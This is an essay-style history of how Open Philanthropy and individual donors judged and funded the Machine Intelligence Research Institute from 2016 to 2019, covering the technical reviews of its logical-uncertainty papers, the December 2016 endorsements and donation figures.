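In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results, four of them about logical uncertainty. Two technical advisers and one or two outside academics read each of the four written papers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the research programme. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper on self-reference in theorem-proving software. By Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the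 research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to very powerful AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations", because it was unsure of its own assessment and valued MIRI's early work, its unusual outlook and its effect on the supply of researchers.

The reviews affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it rejected the top figure mainly because of its doubts about the research. It chose an amount that it felt would signal its attitude accurately, and gave part of the money in recognition of the time MIRI's senior staff had spent helping with the review. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having explained the alignment problem early, regardless of what its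 new research achieved.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year, earlier than it had planned to review the amount. It gave two main reasons. First, a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy was less worried than before that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

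In 2015, one of MIRI's two algorithms gave logically consistent probabilities and the other learned from evidence. Logical induction does both, by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the algorithm's price for the share is its probability. Suppose it prices "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will never have to pay out more than $1, because at most one of the statements is true. A trader can also profit if the prices repeatedly fail to reflect a pattern in the digits. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and this requirement leads to both logical consistency and learning from evidence.

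Logical induction was also the fifth result in the 2016 review, but no outside academic assessed it because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, saw a presentation and wrote reviews. The new praise in 2017 was therefore for stronger work that the earlier academics had never seen, not a second opinion on the papers that had disappointed them.

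In the discussion under MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal, one critic argued that a research group should be able to persuade someone as sympathetic and well informed as Dewey. He bet Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money.

### A field with few qualified reviewers

MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not its research had made progress. Soares had told Beckstead that he saw an 8% chance of outside reviewers thinking well of one of the papers, and a 20% chance for another. He explained afterwards that the proofs were easy. The hard part had been noticing that the problem of logical uncertainty split into two halves, and that the obvious solution to each half ruled out the other. Reviewers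 who looked mainly at the difficulty of the proofs would have missed this.

Open Philanthropy accepted part of this reply. It had struggled to find people with the right background to judge MIRI's work, and could find only one outside reviewer for the theorem-proving paper. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than its other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This could mean that people came to appreciate the research as they understood it better, or that people who already found it promising were more likely to spend years on it. Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked to see papers by newer staff.

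If few people can judge the work, a favourable review can be strong evidence for it even though an unfavourable one is weak evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research has a 10% chance of being valuable, and that a reviewer will be impressed 20% of the time if it is and 2% of the time if it is not. One unimpressed reviewer lowers the chance only to about 8%, while one impressed reviewer raises it to about 53%. Several unimpressed reviewers together are stronger evidence. Eight who judged independently would lower the chance to about 2%, and a ninth who was impressed would bring it back to about 18%. Similarly, one favourable review made a large difference to Open Philanthropy in 2017, but the earlier reviews still counted.

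Dewey doubted that unfamiliarity explained most of the reviewers' reaction. They had described the papers' aims accurately and praised one of them, which he would not have expected if MIRI's style had simply put them off. Academics had also taken up other problems that MIRI had helped to raise, such as designing machines that people can correct. But he knew of one case where a lack of academic support had been misleading. MIRI's decision theory, its account of how an agent should choose, had won little support among philosophers, yet the few he knew to have studied it seriously had convinced him that it was a significant advance. He knew of no comparable group of well-qualified enthusiasts for the rest of the programme.

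In 2017 Dewey estimated that this research, once mature, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI given the alternatives, and about a 20% chance if people pursued few other approaches. The alternative he favoured was to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He thought a 10% chance justified some funding, partly because other funders were likely to neglect the work. But he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, because he thought it was already about the right size to find out whether its approach was useful. A few months later Open Philanthropy made the larger grant, with Beckstead as its investigator. In 2022 Rice and Manheim still counted MIRI's approach among the most controversial in AI safety.

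### The endorsements of December 2016

On 22 December 2016, after supporters had made up the shortfall from its autumn campaign, MIRI directed donors to four people who had publicly supported giving to it. Two of them, Dewey and Beckstead, had written entries for Open Philanthropy's yearly list of staff suggestions. Open Philanthropy introduced these as "reasonably strong options", not outright recommendations, and warned that the explanations were brief and unlikely to persuade readers who did not already put a lot of weight on the recommender's judgement.

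Dewey's most important reason was that MIRI could use more money immediately, which was rare in AI safety. His second reason was its pessimism about standard approaches, because he thought the field needed some people to concentrate on how those approaches might fail. He also admired MIRI for pursuing whatever it believed would be most effective, even though he disagreed with it about what that was. He urged donors to make up their own minds and not to treat Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive.

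Beckstead largely agreed with Dewey but relied more openly on other people's judgement. Christiano and Shulman had told him that the 2016 grant should have been larger. He noted that both had connections to MIRI, and that other people he trusted were unenthusiastic about its research. He also warned that the unenthusiastic people would probably say less in public, so donors who read only the published endorsements would get too favourable an impression of informed opinion. Beckstead's own views on AI risk had been moving closer to Yudkowsky's, and he thought giving to MIRI was a reasonable response to the chance that they would move further.

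Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, gave to MIRI for the first time that year, and Bensinger (2016) shared his reasons with supporters in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*. Cotton-Barratt remained unconvinced that MIRI's agenda was what AI safety needed, but no other agenda had convinced him either. He wanted the field to try several, and MIRI's share of the total effort was shrinking as the more conventional research grew. The newer groups were mostly short of people, while MIRI had candidates and had just missed its funding target. He guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone deciding where to donate rather than where to work.

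He had also read some of MIRI's papers and talked with its researchers over about three years. They had often failed to explain an idea to him, then succeeded more than a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory almost irrelevant to AI safety but had come to see how it could matter. This made him more willing to believe that they had other useful ideas they could not yet explain. He thought Open Philanthropy had been quite unfair about MIRI's progress, because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it. Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in its decision on MIRI, wrote that he had donated that year for strikingly similar reasons.

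The fourth endorsement came from Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst, who compared the main AI safety organisations in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, published in December 2016. He read the papers each had produced that year and weighed them against its spending. He called the logical induction paper "very impressive", and three of the five pieces of work he thought most valuable were wholly or partly MIRI's. He admitted that he had not really followed the mathematics of one of the papers Open Philanthropy had reviewed. He was more confident that the Oxford institute's research would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly, but he thought almost nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped. He decided to give somewhat more to MIRI than to the Oxford institute, and a smaller amount to a third group.

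Hoskin also found faults in the other evaluations. Open Philanthropy had not compared MIRI with any other organisation, and it had disclosed close personal ties between its evaluators and MIRI staff. Cotton-Barratt's choice could not help anyone decide between MIRI and the Oxford institute, because the institute employed him and it would have been inappropriate for him to donate to it. Hoskin himself had once been an intern at MIRI's predecessor.

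Of the four, only Hoskin based his case mainly on MIRI's published research. A year later, writing as Larks, he called its work "a long-shot bet" but "basically irreplaceable". He acknowledged in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, the full version of that comparison, that outsiders would find the quality of the work hard to judge. His donations had depended on being able to read the research, and he was the reviewer who declined to give in 2018 and 2019 because MIRI no longer published enough of it.

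A smaller donor, writing in Bayesian Investor Blog (2016), suggested that MIRI's donations had stagnated partly because its supporters no longer felt part of an embattled tribe, and partly because newer organisations were taking some of the money. The blogger worried that charities would learn to present themselves as fighting a powerful enemy when they should be working on a neglected problem. AI risk groups had recently resisted this temptation, and the blogger gave MIRI a modest sum partly so that donors would not punish the groups for it. This reason appears in none of the four endorsements.

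### Trust at second hand

In Open Philanthropy's next set of staff suggestions, published in December 2017, Dewey wrote that he made his donations for the long-term future through the fund Beckstead managed, because he trusted Beckstead's judgement. The following summer Beckstead awarded more than half of that fund's remaining money to MIRI, so some of Dewey's money probably went to an organisation whose main research he doubted. He had good reasons to delegate, since a fund manager has more time to investigate and can make larger grants, but his doubts about the research no longer limited how much of his money MIRI received.

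Beckstead had by then become more impressed with MIRI's record, including its ability to bring talented people into the field. He said some of his friends had reached similar conclusions, though he was not sure they had the same reasons. When he announced the 2018 grants, EA Funds readers had to consult Open Philanthropy's earlier write-ups for his opinion of each organisation. The fund's donors were thus relying on much the same assessment as Open Philanthropy, though their money appeared in MIRI's accounts as a separate source.

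In the case he wrote for EA Funds in 2019, Habryka cited MIRI's technical work, the character and judgement of its staff, and its support from other funders. He had long doubted that anyone could make progress on the basic theory of intelligent agents. Logical induction surprised him, and he took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could work, though he was unsure whether the result itself would be useful. He also thought MIRI's staff had shown integrity by working on alignment when it offered little money or status, and he expected their decisions often to be right even when he could not understand them. The other funders he cited included Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn.

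Those funders were not all independent of one another. Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI while doubting the value of its research. Habryka could reasonably infer that several informed people thought MIRI was worth supporting, but not that they had all judged its mathematics good.

### Whether criticism reduced giving

If technical criticism strongly influenced donors, contributions should have suffered after Open Philanthropy published its reviews in September 2016. They grew, as the figures from MIRI and MIRI show, in millions of dollars:

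| Contributions | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1.58 | 2.29 | 5.85 |
| Without Open Philanthropy | 1.58 | 1.79 | 4.60 |
| Without Open Philanthropy or cryptocurrency | – | – | 2.14 |

Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, contributions rose about 13% in 2016. Excluding Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency donations, they rose about 20% in 2017, if all of the 2016 money counts as ordinary giving. The number of donors also rose in both years.

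The growth in 2016 is weak evidence, because most of the year had passed before the reviews appeared. Borgeson's $300,000 gift, which seems to have arrived before the autumn campaign opened, was also larger than the $201,000 increase. MIRI's own forecast is a better comparison. During its investigation, Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI expected $1.6–2 million in 2016 from other sources. MIRI received $1.79 million, almost exactly the middle of that range. The reviews evidently did not cause a collapse, but the range is wide enough that MIRI could have lost $100,000 or more because of them and still landed within it.

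For a few weeks it looked as if the reviews might have seriously hurt fundraising. Four days before the campaign closed, MIRI had received only about 35–60% of what Soares would have expected from past campaigns. The critic who bet against Shulman suggested that a mixed verdict from a respected organisation had made supporters less enthusiastic. The recovery in December counts against this explanation because, judging by MIRI's records, existing donors seem to have been waiting for the end of the year. But the recovery doesn't rule it out, since the four endorsements came out at about the same time and may have won back some supporters the reviews had discouraged.

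MIRI retained 89% of its 2015 support, measured in dollars. This is better evidence than the growth in total income, because established donors were the most likely to have heard about the reviews. But MIRI gave no comparable figure for earlier years, so 89% could have been a fall from its usual level.

The growth in 2017 is even harder to interpret. Without BERI's grants, the increase shrinks to about 9% or disappears, depending on which of MIRI's cryptocurrency figures is used. Interest in AI safety was also growing quickly. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several developments in 2016 that helped bring the subject into the mainstream, including a new research centre at Berkeley, a widely read paper on practical safety problems and the Obama administration's attention to AI. Giving to MIRI might have grown even faster if the reviews had been favourable.

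Many donors may never have read the criticism of MIRI's research, so their donations do not necessarily mean that they considered and rejected it. Roughly 350 of the donors in 2016 were new or returning after a gap, and MIRI did not report asking any of them what they knew of its research. The largest cryptocurrency donors did not publicly explain their donations, and rising prices had given them far more money to donate.

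Technical judgement had its clearest effect on Open Philanthropy's own grants. Because of its doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1 million a year less than the largest grant it had considered in 2016, a difference nearly five times the increase in everyone else's giving that year. One favourable review then helped to restore most of that difference. Among smaller donors, Hoskin also followed his reading of the research when making his decisions, but the accounts do not show how many others did the same.

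### Two readings of the record

On one reading, funders relied on social trust. MIRI's supporters had mostly found it through Yudkowsky's writing, and many of its larger funders knew its staff or one another. Beckstead cited Christiano and Shulman, Dewey gave through Beckstead, and Habryka cited Open Philanthropy. Most of these people said they could not fully assess the research. Trust explains well why support continued when the technical evidence was mixed or, after 2018, largely private. It explains less well why Open Philanthropy gave only a third of the maximum in 2016, or why Hoskin stopped giving after years of support.

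The other reading is that the funders made a sensible bet under deep uncertainty. They thought AI might threaten everyone's survival, and they knew of few organisations working on the problem full-time. A small chance of an important result could justify a $500,000 grant, especially when other funders were unlikely to pay for the work. Relying on trusted people was also reasonable for a donor who could not check the research alone, since even Dewey was still unsure after spending 100 hours on it with access to MIRI's staff.

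This argument supports funding MIRI but does not establish how much it should receive. Dewey thought MIRI was already large enough to test its approach when it was spending about $2 million a year, and by 2019 it was spending three times that. But he was writing about agent foundations, and much of the added spending went to newer research he had not assessed. A funder who wanted MIRI to keep expanding needed another reason, such as confidence in the new projects or in the people running them.

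Open Philanthropy had set conditions that would have helped to tell the two readings apart. In 2016 it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew its support then, it would probably need a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's new machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. In 2017 the review of logical induction partly met the first condition, and MIRI largely set the machine-learning agenda aside. Open Philanthropy added a second large grant in 2019 without publishing a new technical assessment. Its committee members may have had good reasons for the amounts they chose, but they did not publish those reasons.

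The two readings also overlap. Nobody can fund every neglected idea that has a small chance of being important, and MIRI's funders chose this one partly because they trusted the people who proposed it. A fair test would compare MIRI with an equally neglected group, doing equally uncertain research, whose staff the funders didn't know. Soares knew of no other group doing this kind of work, so the funders never had to choose between two such groups.
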